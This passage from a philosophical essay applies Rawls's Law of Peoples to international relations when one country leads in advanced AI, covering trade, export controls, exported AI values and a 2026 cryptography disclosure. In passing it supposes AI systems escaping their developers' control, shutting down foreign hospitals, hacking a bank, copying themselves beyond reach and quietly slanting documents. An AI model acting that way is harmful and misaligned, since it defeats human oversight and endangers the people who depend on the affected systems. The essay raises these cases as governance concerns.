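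Countries that reject Rawls's theory could reach a similar bargain out of prudence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) proposes that the United States and China agree now that whichever wins the race to superintelligence will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. It argues that both would prefer a guaranteed 20% of power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything. The expected share is the same, so the guarantee is better only if a country values the first part of its share more than later additions. If value rose with the square root of the share, and having everything were worth 1, the guarantee would be worth about 0.45 and the gamble 0.2.

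A people that wants safety and free institutions plausibly has preferences of that kind. A state that wants to rank first may not, since a 20% share could leave it far behind. The bargain also needs real uncertainty about who will lead, because a side that already has superintelligence no longer has an incentive to share. Rawls's agreement, because it is hypothetical, binds the leader as much after the race as before it.

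### Objections to the way the parties choose

Rawls never offers his parties a choice like the one in the table, because he thinks they would have no reason to look beyond the eight principles. Thomas Pogge, a former student of Rawls, objects that they would have two reasons. Poor societies find it harder to sustain stable, well-ordered institutions, so a party that might represent a poor society would want an economic order that kept its people comfortably above the minimum. Large inequalities between countries also encourage corruption, because officials in a poor country can gain more by serving rich foreign governments and companies than by serving their own citizens. Both reasons would be stronger if one country had transformative AI and much of the world's income.

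Pogge also objects to the structure of the theory. Rawls's citizens choose a standard of justice and use it to design their institutions and adjust them as circumstances change. His peoples choose the rules directly, so they have no agreed way to revise them when the world changes. A technology with effects like those of the industrial revolution would be a clear example of such a change.

Rawls has a partial defence. His parties debate how to interpret the eight principles, which he says can be read in many ways, so they have more room than Pogge's description suggests. Pogge mentions another possible defence, that rigid rules leave less room for error and corrupt judgment, but he asks why this should count between countries and not within them. Unequal power could explain the difference. If a leading country had to follow only a general standard, such as the good of the poorest peoples,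 it could argue that its own dominance met the standard, and weaker countries would have trouble proving otherwise. It would find it much harder to argue its way around a flat ban on intervention.

This defence works well for the rules of restraint, since a weak country is better off with a fixed rule against attack than with a formula. It does not help with matters that the eight principles do not cover. On those matters the parties need alternatives to compare, and they may look for some because Rawls admits that his list is incomplete.

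In *Rawls's Law of Peoples* (2000), Allen Buchanan accepts that representatives of peoples could sensibly choose rules for relations between states. But he thinks they would choose quite different rules if Rawls took account of the global basic structure, meaning the worldwide institutions that help determine how well each society can do. He also denies that the populations of real states are peoples in Rawls's sense. He thinks Rawls wrote rules for a "vanished Westphalian world" of separate, self-sufficient states, and that this is why the theory has no principles for distributing wealth between countries or for conflicts between groups within a country.

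Rawls accepts that relations between peoples have a structure. In §3.2 he says the Law of Peoples may be viewed as governing it, and in §4.5 he requires peoples to correct any unjustified distributive effects of their joint organisations. But he resists treating this structure like that of a single country, where one government makes the laws, collects the taxes and can compel everybody to take part. Peoples join these organisations voluntarily, and the parties would want to keep it that way because each is protecting its independence.

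Buchanan's objection is therefore stronger when countries are less free to stay out. In 2026 a country that dislikes American terms can use an open Chinese or American model and lose a few months of progress. Without such alternatives, the leader's decisions about chips, prices and access would shape other societies much as a government's decisions shape its own society. The parties would then have good reason to protect each people's ability to refuse the leader's terms, whether or not they also adopted a principle for distributing wealth.

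### A rule against exporting danger

None of Rawls's eight principles plainly covers an accident. Suppose that an AI system escaped the leader's control and shut down hospitals abroad. The leader would not have started a war, interfered in another people's politics or broken a treaty. The principle that peoples must respect each other's independence might cover this case. In §4.3 Rawls makes each people responsible for its own territory and environment, and says that it cannot make up for neglecting them by conquest or by migrating without consent. This could easily be extended to say that a people may not pass the dangers of its projects on to its neighbours, but Rawls does not extend it.

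The danger is serious because nobody can yet rule it out. Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, said in July that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm (quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). In a later brief on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, the panel urged governments to add safeguards without waiting for a full scientific explanation of how accidents happen (reported in TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI, il panel ONU chiede regole subito ai governi*).

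One possible rule would give every people a veto over dangerous projects elsewhere. This would protect followers from the leader's mistakes, but it would also let any government block another country's medicine and industry, perhaps only to hold back a rival. A party that might represent the leader could not accept that, and neither could one whose people were considering some other risky project.

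Another possible rule would let countries take risks if they paid for the damage. At a UN summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November 2026, the country's prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed that a leading AI laboratory should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Payment makes sense for a hacked bank, but it doesn't protect against a disaster too large for anyone to pay for, or one that leaves few survivors to compensate.

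The parties would need a rule in between, perhaps this one: *a people must not expose others to grave danger from technology that it or its companies develop, unless it keeps to limits those others had a fair part in setting, allows independent checks, and warns them promptly of accidents.* The leader could accept this rule because it would keep its technology and no single country could stop it. A follower would have a say in the limits and some warning of accidents. The rule would have to cover models that a company uses internally, because a system can escape or cause damage before anyone sells it.

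Mottley also said that a buyer must be able to cut off a model in an emergency, and that this "has to be a condition of the sale". This demand fits the same rule, since a party that might represent a small country would insist on such a switch. The switch would not help against a system that had already copied itself elsewhere.

The rule would slow the leader down, and the leader might object that an outlaw state will use the delay to catch up. The parties could allow for this by making the limits bind every country able to build such systems and having the same independent inspectors check them all. They could not let each country decide for itself when a rival's threat excused it from the rule, because any country could then exempt itself.

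### Institutions that peoples would share

Someone has to set the limits and carry out the checks. In §4.5 Rawls imagines three cooperative organisations: one to keep trade fair, a bank that lends to peoples, and a Confederation of Peoples with a role like the United Nations'. Some organisations of this kind might also act on behalf of all well-ordered peoples against a government that gravely violates human rights (§4.1).

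The UN's two AI bodies do much less. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) established a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity for three years, and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which lasts up to two days. No more than two panel members may share a nationality or an affiliation. The panel summarises research in one main report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Assembly excluded military AI from both bodies' work, so neither can discuss the use of AI that most threatens other peoples' security.

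Even this panel was opposed by the leading country, the United States, which voted against it with Paraguay when the Assembly appointed it in February 2026, while 117 countries voted in favour. The American representative appealed to sovereignty and called the two bodies a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Parties behind the veil would find this objection hard to make, because a panel that cannot tell any government what to do does not threaten independence. A party that might represent a country without AI laboratories would also want some source of evidence other than the leading country.

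The first Dialogue took place in Geneva in July, with delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never before taken part in any discussion of AI, allAfrica reported. This wider participation is some progress towards Rawls's third principle, that peoples are parties to the agreements that bind them, but the Dialogue produced no binding agreement.

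Tanner and colleagues note that in the consultations beforehand, governments ranked help in building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Governments know whether their countries are ahead or behind, and most are behind. Rawls's parties do not know this about their own peoples, so they would have to give weight to both aims.

At the Barbados summit, Guterres called on governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips that poorer countries could share. These would roughly correspond to Rawls's cooperative bank, with computing power in place of loans.

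A body with real powers would probably not treat all countries alike. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from advancing towards superintelligence. They would be the first members of the agreement's executive council, and other countries with significant power or leverage might join later. The paper's reasons are that any agreement needs these two countries most and that a small council can act quickly.

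Rawls allows peoples to accept functional inequalities once their basic equality is secure, so he would not reject the draft just for being unequal. Inspecting the largest data centres may well require the cooperation of the countries that own them. But the draft would let two countries decide because they are strong, and their decisions would affect countries that had no vote. A party that didn't know whether its people would sit on the council might still agree if all peoples had approved the council's mandate and could review it after a fixed period. It would also want countries outside the council to have some way to challenge a decision.

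### Whether a leader without rivals would keep the rules

Good rules are of little use if the leader drops them as soon as it can. Rawls wants a people to honour fair terms "even in those cases where that people might profit by violating them" (§3.3). The trust behind a peace that is stable for the right reasons comes from what he calls moral learning (§5.1), in which peoples see that others intend to comply, find that the rules serve them well, and gradually accept the rules as an ideal of conduct.

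A sudden lead in AI could disrupt trust between countries in two ways. First, it could quickly make cheating easier to get away with, when trust built over decades rested partly on cheating being hard to get away with. Second, it could make good faith harder to see. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government assume that those who govern and those who are governed have roughly comparable understanding. He is writing about a superintelligent AI with authority over humans, so the comparison with two countries is loose. The leader's officials would still be human and could explain themselves, and other countries would have capable AI of their own. Even so, a country that could not tell whether the leader's systems were inside its networks could not see that the leader intended to comply.

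Realists expect a country with no rivals to do as it pleases. Rawls replies in part with an argument from the French philosopher Montesquieu, that trade promotes peace because a country can buy what it lacks more cheaply than it can take it by conquest (§5.2). Transformative AI might weaken this reason for peace. A leading country whose machines made nearly everything it wanted would lose less by falling out with its customers. But it would also have less to gain by conquering them, except for scarce things such as minerals and land.

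The remaining temptation is the wish to come first. Rawls thinks satisfied peoples do not feel this wish strongly enough to go to war over it, but he accepts Aron's warning that one powerful state bent on expansion and glory is enough to keep the cycle of war going. He also says his view of lasting peace must be supported by historical evidence, which does not yet exist for a democracy without a serious competitor.

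Self-interest might partly make up for a lack of trust. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models two rivals deciding whether to keep an agreement not to race. In the model, even a 10% perceived chance of catastrophe could be enough to make them keep it. This assumes that each side values winning only moderately more than the existing balance, and that the side that cheats first has at most a 75% chance of winning.

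A simplified example shows how much depends on that last number. Suppose the existing balance is worth 1 to each side, winning 1.5, losing 0, and catastrophe −1. With no risk of catastrophe, a cheat with a 75% chance of winning would have an expected value of 1.125. With a 10% risk, the expected value is 0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1, or about 0.91, so keeping the agreement is better. If the cheat's lead is large enough to raise its chance of winning to 95%, the expected value at the same risk is about 1.18, and cheating is better.

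In a real negotiation, too, the countries' incentives may depend heavily on how far the leader is ahead of the next country, as *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes. An agreement that two close rivals would keep out of self-interest may not survive once one of them pulls ahead. The end of 2026, when the gap is about half a year, is therefore a better time to make an agreement than any later time when the gap is larger.

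A country that no longer fears other governments still has reason to fear losing control of its own AI. In the simplified model, the 95% leader keeps the agreement if it rates catastrophe at about −3 or lower, and a government that took human extinction seriously would rate it much lower. This gives the leader a selfish reason to accept limits on dangerous development, but not to leave weak countries alone, since bullying them would not make its AI any less safe.

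To hold the leading state to these rules, Rawls relies on its own citizens. In §6.2 he says that they should think of themselves as executives and legislators, ask what foreign policy would be most reasonable, and reject officials who break the Law of Peoples. Voters can remove a government that no other country can punish, but only for violations they know about, and AI would make operations like the coups Rawls describes easier to hide.

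## Checking the leader's conduct: coercion, influence and control of supply

Citizens can hold a leading state to the Law of Peoples only if they can tell when it breaks the rules. An invasion is easy to recognise, but advanced AI offers less visible ways to pressure other countries. A government could switch off a service that foreign hospitals use, steer what foreign voters read, or open messages that foreign officials think are private. Rawls discusses none of these, so judging them means going back to the reasons behind his principles.

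### Four questions about any act

Three of the eight principles bear most directly on a leader's peaceful conduct: independence, equality and non-intervention. §3.3 adds proper respect, meaning recognition as an equal. Turned into questions about a particular act, they come to this:

1. *Independence.* Can the other people still decide the matter for itself?
2. *Equality.* Does the leader sincerely believe that the other people would accept these terms if the two were equally strong?
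3. *Non-intervention.* Does the act leave the other people's government and institutions to its own members?
4. *Respect.* Would the leader openly admit what it is doing, and give reasons that the other people could share?

The fourth question comes partly from §7.1, where Rawls says that peoples owe one another a "duty of civility", which requires them to justify their actions in terms that other peoples can accept. An act that fails one question is not necessarily wrong, but the leader has to justify it, because Rawls holds that denying respect to another people requires strong reasons (§7.3).

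Liberal and decent peoples have the same claim to toleration. For Rawls, tolerating a non-liberal people means both refraining from military, economic or diplomatic sanctions to make it change its ways and treating it as an equal member of the Society of Peoples. Outlaw states have no claim to this toleration, though the limits on self-defence still restrict what others may do to them.

### Threats and covert influence

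In a note to §5.2, Rawls says that a liberal people may go to war before anyone has attacked it if a state presses it to accept terms so oppressive that no self-respecting liberal people could reasonably be expected to agree. His example is Germany's demand to France before the First World War. Germany intended to ask for the fortresses of Toul and Verdun as a guarantee of French neutrality.

If a leader threatened to shut down the AI running a country's hospitals and power grid unless the country handed over a naval base, it would be making a similar demand without deploying troops. Rawls's note implies that pressure alone can be grave enough to count as a threat to a people's freedom, though he does not say that cutting off a service is an attack.

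Ordinary trade disputes involve threats too, and condemning them all would be absurd. When two economies of similar size threaten each other with tariffs, each can hurt the other and each can walk away. A country that depends on the leader's AI can do neither. The subject of the threat also matters. If the leader threatens to cut off a country for passing its model to a militia, the threat concerns the danger of the product, and two equal peoples could agree to that condition. But a leader that threatens to stop supplying a country's hospitals if the country taxes its companies is using dependence on AI to win an unrelated dispute.

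Covert influence fails the question about respect almost by definition, since it works only if nobody admits to it. An intelligence agency therefore may not run ten thousand artificial personas in a neighbour's election, even to help the more liberal candidate. But Rawls allows a good deal of open influence. He says in §11.2 that liberal peoples may criticise decent societies, and in §11.3 that private citizens may raise money to help another society become more liberal. So a president may call a neighbour's law unjust, and a charity may openly pay for AI legal advice for the neighbour's dissidents.

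Companies are a harder case because Rawls's principles bind peoples. Suppose a company in the leading country adjusted its chatbot to favour a foreign party that promised it lower taxes. The company would break none of the principles, but a modest extension of §4.3 would still make its government responsible for what it allows from its own territory. If officials knew and did nothing because the favoured party also suited them, it would be fair to treat the interference as the leader's own.

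### Access with political conditions

Rawls objects even to some rewards. In §11.3 he argues that a liberal government should not pay other peoples to become more liberal. He also argues that an organisation like the United Nations should not offer its members such incentives, because this would cause serious conflict among them. A decent people may ask for a loan to reform itself, but the lender should treat the request like any other. Rawls reasons that self-determination is an important good for a people, and that a liberal foreign policy should not even appear coercive.

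Cheap access to advanced AI in return for elections is this kind of incentive, and it would fail Rawls's test even if the elections were desirable and the buyer agreed. How far the buyer really agrees depends on its alternatives, and a simple calculation shows how much.

Suppose the leader's model is worth $10 billion a year to a country. An older open-weight model would be worth $8 billion and cost $1 billion to run, for a net gain of $7 billion. The country will then pay at most $3 billion for the leader's model, because above that price it does better with the open one. If open models fall so far behind that they become useless, the country is better off accepting any deal that costs it less than $10 billion. The leader can then extract up to $7 billion more, and it can take the difference in military bases or votes at the United Nations. It can do this without making a threat, because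 the country has lost the alternative that gave it bargaining power.

Conditions that concern the danger of the technology are easier to defend. A leader may reasonably ask buyers to secure a model against theft, report accidents and keep the model away from outlaw states, since it could accept the same terms as a buyer. It may also refuse to supply tools for torture or ethnic persecution, because the sixth principle commits every people to honor human rights. Requiring a buyer to use no Chinese equipment is more doubtful. Espionage can be a real risk, but the requirement also protects American companies from competition, and a buyer with no alternative supplier cannot make the seller prove its motive. Conditions on aid to burdened societies raise further questions because the donor has a duty to give it.

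### Values built into exported AI

A leader can also influence other societies without asking them for anything, because the AI it sells reflects judgments about right and wrong. When a user wants help with a blasphemous joke or asks whether to refuse an arranged marriage, the assistant's response depends largely on how its developers trained it, usually in another country.

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) uses Rawls to explain why it is a problem for developers to build their own morality into AI, even if they are sure it is true. They could not convince everyone by evidence and reason alone, because reasonable people hold different beliefs about value. They would therefore be imposing their morality on people who reject it, and with a powerful technology this could become a form of domination. Gabriel's alternative is an "overlapping consensus", a set of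 principles that people with different religions and philosophies can all accept, each for their own reasons.

Gabriel sees three difficulties with the simplest way to apply this, which is to align each system with the principles of justice of the society that uses it. Some societies widely support oppressive practices, and governing a territory does not in itself give anyone the right to decide how AI is used there. Morally serious groups with different principles still come into conflict. And AI may be hard to divide by country, much as the internet kept its basic design despite governments' efforts to localise it. He therefore looks for a global consensus and considers human rights the best candidate, which have defenders in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought.

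Gabriel himself concludes that talk of an overlapping consensus on AI "may be premature". A survey of 84 codes of AI ethics found agreement on principles such as fairness and transparency, but the codes differ on what these principles require. Companies wrote the largest share of the codes, and Africa, Central Asia and much of Latin America had little part in them.

Rawls's list of human rights is shorter than Gabriel's, which may include health care and education. In a note to §10.2, Rawls suggests that Articles 3 to 18 of the Universal Declaration of 1948 are human rights proper. Those articles cover life, freedom from torture and freedom of religion, but not free expression, peaceful assembly and elections, which are in Articles 19 to 21. A leader that followed Rawls could build its models to refuse to help with ethnic persecution anywhere in the world. But it would need a further argument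 before selling a decent people a model that refused to help their government run a political system without competing parties.

Later writers disagree about whether to look for a consensus. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, reject the assumption that rational people with enough time and information would agree on a single ethics. They want communities to customise AI for themselves, with authority spread among many institutions. They would ask "How can we live together?" instead of how to align AI with human values.

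This fits Rawls's respect for different societies, but he differs from Leibo and colleagues on what holds an order together. They think that stability can come from legitimacy, and also from coercion, self-interest or habit. Rawls would call an order that rests on coercion or self-interest alone a balance of forces. Such an order between a dominant country and its customers might be very stable even if the customers had good reason to resent it.

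Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, want much less variation. They think all AI should meet a fixed minimum standard of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, but can otherwise differ in language, manners and legitimate trade-offs. Most peoples could probably accept honesty and accuracy. Lawfulness is harder to define for an exported system, because someone has to decide whose law applies. Using the leader's law would impose foreign law on users, while using the law of the user's country would let a persecuting government set the standard itself. Rawls's urgent human rights would help, since they bind every government whatever its own laws say.

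*Positive Alignment* (2026) rejects the "naive assumption of global consensus" but proposes that organisations anchor their systems to values that recur across many cultures, such as bodily safety and the ability to form relationships.

Under all of these proposals, someone still has to choose the values. In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) argue that three common methods (collecting opinions from the public, training on people's ratings of answers, and training on a written list of principles) all fail to give an AI system political legitimacy when it takes a side on questions about which reasonable people disagree. In later work, Gabriel turns to fair procedures instead. Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A matter of principle?*, argue that neither following users' intentions nor being helpful, honest and harmless gives AI enough guidance.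 The abstract of a talk at the University of Oxford proposes aligning AI with whatever principles come out of fair processes, because these can be justified to the people whom AI affects. Bashir objects that Gabriel says little about who would control the procedures.

With one leading country, its companies would probably choose the values in its models, under government oversight. Rawls's third principle, that peoples are parties to the agreements that bind them, does not obviously apply to a product, since nobody has to buy it and a buyer who can retrain a model can change its values. But when there is no comparable alternative, the values in the leader's models come close to being rules for everybody who uses them. The leader could then meet the third principle by giving other peoples a part in setting the minimum values for its models, and by letting buyers see and change any values beyond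 that minimum.

Hidden values in a model are worse than unfamiliar ones. If a foreign ministry drafted its positions with an imported model that quietly softened every passage critical of the leader, that would be covert influence. It would fail all four questions even if the softened drafts were wiser.

### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

A real case involving encryption arose at the end of 2026. Encryption protects bank transfers, medical records and diplomatic messages by relying on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Much of the world uses the same few methods, so a weakness in the mathematics exposes many countries at once.

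Anthropic and OpenAI said on 5 December that their researchers had separately found such weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The companies promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected methods and are withholding how and exactly when they found the flaws. They say the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the American standards for post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist future quantum computers.

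The rest of the world first heard from Washington on 2 December, when the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US bodies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). They saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA separately urged operators of America's most sensitive military and classified networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods. By the next day, British and Australian agencies and eight technology companies had joined the call (Kovacs, 2026, *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*).

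Telling Washington first breaks none of the eight principles. If the companies had told every government at once, they would have told the ones most likely to attack. The way Washington then warned the public was also largely reasonable, because anyone can adopt the post-quantum standards, so other countries got the remedy without the instructions for an attack.

The delay between the discovery and the warning is harder to judge. While the warning was delayed, the US government could prepare and others could not. Parties behind the veil don't know whether they represent the country whose laboratories find a flaw or one whose banks depend on the broken method. They could accept a delay long enough to prepare a safe warning, but not one that lasted as long as the secret was useful to the finder.

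What a government may do with such knowledge depends on the use:

- It may repair its own systems, and it owes this to its citizens.
- It may not withhold a warning from other well-ordered peoples in order to keep their systems open. In §4.2 Rawls expects peoples to help one another in famine and drought, and a warning costs far less than grain.
- It may not trade the warning for concessions, since the other people would be paying to escape a danger that the seller could remove for almost nothing.
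- It may not use the flaw to tamper with the systems of a well-ordered people. Digital signatures let a computer check that an update really comes from its maker, so someone who could forge them might plant software in a foreign power station.

Reading another country's messages is the hardest use to judge. The rules of self-defence cover it when the target is an aggressor. Rawls gives no rule for ordinary spying on other well-ordered peoples, and most large countries do it, so his text does not plainly forbid it. But his account of trust counts against it, since a government that read its allies' instructions to their negotiators before every negotiation would be unlikely to admit it. Upgrading their encryption now would not fully protect the allies, because a government could still decode any old messages it had recorded.

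Some countries may also be less able than others to act on the warning. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that the NSA told operators of its own networks to list every system that relies on vulnerable methods and to plan for replacing hardware where necessary. It also warned them that delay could raise costs. A poor country may hear the warning on the same day as the United States and still take years longer to replace its systems. Its finance ministry also has to choose what to replace first without knowing which methods are weak. A leader could help by ranking the most urgent replacements, as long as the ranking did not point attackers to the flaw.

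The NSA also asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research, according to a New York Times report carried in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies appear to be continuing, and argue that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Rawls gives no foreign country a right to American research, so the US government may restrict it. Either choice still affects other peoples, because a halt would leave flaws for someone else to find and continued work puts more dangerous knowledge in the hands of two companies and one government.

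Keeping the exact dates secret may be sensible, but it prevents outsiders from working out how long Washington knew before everyone else, or whether it used the time only for defence. Other peoples then have to rely on American good faith. One remedy would be a confidential record of who knew what and when, which inspectors from several countries could examine after the methods were out of use.

### Fair trade and control of supply

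In §4.5 Rawls says that peoples behind the veil would agree to fair standards of trade, because none would know whether its economy was large or small. He assumes that free, competitive trade within a fair framework benefits everyone, "at least in the longer run". He also assumes that larger nations with wealthier economies "will not attempt to monopolize the market", form a cartel or act as an oligopoly.

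The framework matters because, according to a note, market transactions will not remain fair unless fair background conditions exist and peoples maintain them from one generation to the next. Without those conditions, unjustified inequalities will gradually develop, so a long series of voluntary deals can still produce an unfair result.

The condition about monopoly is an assumption in Rawls's argument, not one of the eight principles, so a leader could say that it never promised to satisfy it. But the standards of fair trade are meant to keep the market free and competitive, and a party that might represent a small economy would have no reason to accept free trade with a country that was free to corner the market. By inference, a leader that tries to monopolise AI breaks those standards. A leader that simply built the best model first has not tried to monopolise AI. Its duty starts when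 it takes steps to keep others out, or when a lead that it won fairly has lasted so long that the background conditions no longer hold.

**Chip export controls** limit competition in AI models, although they turn away chip buyers, which a monopolist usually wouldn't do. Chips are an input to AI, so a country that withholds them from rivals protects its lead in models. When several chip-making countries agree on the restrictions, they also act much like a cartel. A genuine danger can justify such restrictions, as it can for weapons.

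The justification covers only what the danger requires. Controls that aim to keep another people's companies uncompetitive fail the test of equality, and American officials have defended the same policy both as a safety measure and as a way to keep a lasting advantage. Washington's case would be stronger if the controls had published criteria, ended when the danger did, and let a well-ordered people such as India buy freely once it had shown that it would not pass the chips on. The case would be weaker if the controls grew stricter whenever a competitor caught up.

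**Closed models** do not break any rule simply by being secret, since peoples may protect trade secrets. Several American companies sell them, and competition between these companies keeps prices down. Competition does less to secure supply, because the US government can order all of them to stop serving a country. A foreign buyer that spreads its contracts among three American suppliers could therefore lose all three at once.

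The United States does not accept that kind of dependence for itself, as the White House's June memorandum on military suppliers shows. By the criterion of reciprocity, Washington should find it reasonable for other peoples to ask the same of American suppliers. They might ask for copies of the AI systems that run on their own territory, long notice before any withdrawal, or a version that a neutral party would release if the supplier cut them off.

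**Open-weight releases** do best by Rawls's standards of trade, because buyers keep what they have downloaded and can change its values or switch suppliers. But a rich company could give models away until local developers in other countries went out of business, then stop, leaving those countries more dependent than before. Releases are also dangerous because they reach outlaw states too and nobody can recall them. Anthropic and OpenAI are now strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to attack cryptography, but users of an open model could remove such safeguards.

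Releasing a more capable model openly is both fairer and more dangerous. For most abilities, delaying open release by some months, as happens now, seems a tolerable compromise because followers keep a usable alternative. For an ability such as breaking encryption, other peoples have more reason to want a warning and a fix than to want the model.

### Power that the leader never uses

The tests so far concern the leader's actions. Suppose the leader could read foreign messages, shut down foreign hospitals and swing foreign elections, but never does any of these things or anything else objectionable. Rawls's eight principles then give no grounds for objecting to it.

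The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit developed the international side of his theory of freedom in "A Republican Law of Peoples" (2010), whose title echoes Rawls's, and restated it in *The Globalized Republican Ideal* (2016). He defines freedom as *non-domination*. A person is free in a choice to the extent that nobody else has a power of arbitrary interference in it, meaning the ability to interfere intentionally without that person's permission or control. Interference includes removing an option, penalising it, or misrepresenting it by deception or manipulation. In the extreme case, the stronger party can interfere without opposition or loss to itself.

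Freedom in this sense requires that others be unable to interfere with a person, even if they turned hostile or the person wanted something they disliked. Pettit gives the example of a benevolent colonial government that protects its subjects well. The subjects are still unfree because their protection depends on the government's good will. Under his "eyeball test", people have enough protection when they can look others in the eye without reason for fear or deference. He wants free peoples to have the same standing in relation to other states, international agencies and multinational corporations.

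Suppose a small country drops a resolution criticising the leader because its ministers know that the leader runs their hospitals. The leader has sent no message and may not even have noticed. On Rawls's principles no one has grounds to object, but on Pettit's account the country was already unfree before it dropped the resolution, and its ministers' deference is to be expected.

Rawls has more to say about this case than his list of principles suggests, since parties behind the veil of ignorance would not leave their independence to the leader's good will. But his solution depends heavily on a people's character. He expects a satisfied people that keeps the rules to earn the others' trust. Pettit would say that the followers could still be unfree even if that trust were well founded.

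Rawls's defenders can object that Pettit's standard is too strict for a world of unequal countries. The United States could have ruined many small states in 1999, and Canada has kept its self-respect beside a far stronger neighbour. If every such imbalance is a wrong, the charge of domination means little. A remedy could also be worse than the problem, since any body strong enough to check a superpower might dominate everybody else. Pettit counts domination by international agencies as domination too, so he cannot simply call for a stronger agency.

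The reply to the first objection is that Pettit defines domination as a matter of degree. In 1999 a government that coerced a small country usually lost money and allies and got bad publicity, and the coercion often failed. The leader in this example can interfere with few such losses, and perhaps without anyone finding out. Unlike Canada's position, this comes close to Pettit's extreme case.

His account is weaker on who may complain of domination. *The Domination of States* (2016) attributes to him the view that only states that properly represent their people have a valid claim against domination from outside. That would leave a decent people like Kazanistan with a doubtful claim, although Rawls treats it as an equal. *The Domination of States* replies that whoever dominates a state, representative or not, also dominates its people, at least in their power to decide on a constitution.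 This seems right for AI. If the leader could control the Emirates' networks, residents who hoped to reform their government would have to contend with a foreign power as well as their own rulers.

Countries may also become dependent on AI without anyone dominating them. If every country's economy relied on AI from a few companies, and competition kept each company from exploiting anyone, nobody would hold the kind of intentional power that Pettit describes. Small countries might still be unable to refuse the market's terms. Rawls's concern for fair background conditions fits that situation better than Pettit's account does.

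Pettit gives the better account of supremacy that the leader never uses. He explains why other peoples have reason to object before anyone has mistreated them, and why a promise of good behaviour does not meet the objection. Rawls better explains which peoples have a claim to object. The objection does not require the leader to destroy its models or hand them over. The leader can reduce its power to interfere unchecked by letting others run its systems on their own territory, accepting inspectors whom it does not appoint, and leaving alternatives in place even when it could crowd them out. Each of these steps has drawbacks, and a leader that faces an aggressive rival will say that it cannot accept them.

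## Judging appeals to self-defence and emergency

A leading state that refuses such steps will usually say that a dangerous rival would overtake it if it relaxed. In September 2026 President Trump rejected calls to slow AI development because "whoever wins AI wins", as Kumari (2026) reported in *AI slow down*. The rival could make the same argument. A government that claims self-defence has to show that a particular country threatens other peoples and that its measures address that threat.

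### What self-defence permits

Rawls gives the right of self-defence to every society that is not aggressive and honours human rights, even if it is not well-ordered (§13.2). Well-ordered peoples go to war only when they "sincerely and reasonably believe" that an outlaw state's expansionist policies seriously endanger their safety and security (§13.1). This rules out pretexts as insincere and vague fears as unreasonable. The danger must also come from what the other government does abroad.

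This last point matters when Washington claims self-defence against China. If China is an outlaw state because of its treatment of the Uyghurs, other peoples may condemn and pressure it, but that treatment does not endanger their safety. The claim has to rest on something else, most plausibly what China might do to Taiwan with better weapons.

A state that pleads self-defence or emergency must also identify a specific danger. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, complains that warnings about a Chinese lead seldom specify what China would lead in. One country can have the best model while another has more AI at work in its factories, and either advantage may disappear with the next release. He thinks a gap matters when it changes what one side can do to the other, for example if China could attack American weapons and infrastructure through computer networks while American systems could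 neither detect the attacks nor recover from them. Evidence of such a gap could make a belief in danger reasonable in Rawls's sense, but a fall to second place on a leaderboard could not.

Most of what a leader does to a rival falls well short of war, and Rawls permits such measures more readily. He doubts that criticism from a shared forum will be enough by itself, so well-ordered peoples may also firmly refuse an outlaw regime economic and other assistance, and exclude it from cooperative arrangements that benefit their members (§13.3). Which of these to use is a matter of political judgment about the likely consequences. Refusing to sell advanced chips to an outlaw state easily counts as one of these measures. It should require less evidence than an attack would, because the other country keeps its territory and independence.

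These steps all serve the long-run aim of bringing every society to honour the Law of Peoples and become a full member in good standing. A restriction can serve that aim if it would end when the rival changed its conduct, but not if it is designed to keep the rival behind whatever it does. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib 2026) predicts that China will not agree to slow AI development on terms that leave it permanently in second place, and argues that the United States should be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. Rawls's text allows pressure on an outlaw state to accept limits that bind both sides. It does not support a demand for permanent second place, because that demand would remain however well China behaved.

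### What carries over from nuclear weapons

Rawls's book comes closest to defending the possession of a dangerous technology in its brief remark on nuclear weapons. He thinks well-ordered peoples could ban these weapons among themselves but should keep some while outlaw states exist, to hold those states at bay and to make sure they do not obtain and use such weapons.

An appeal to self-defence supports much less than supremacy. A country can deter a stronger enemy as long as enough of its weapons would survive an attack, and for decades China relied on a few hundred warheads or fewer while the United States had many thousands. By analogy, a people facing an outlaw state with advanced AI could keep enough AI capability to defend itself and deter aggression, whether or not its AI was the best in the world.

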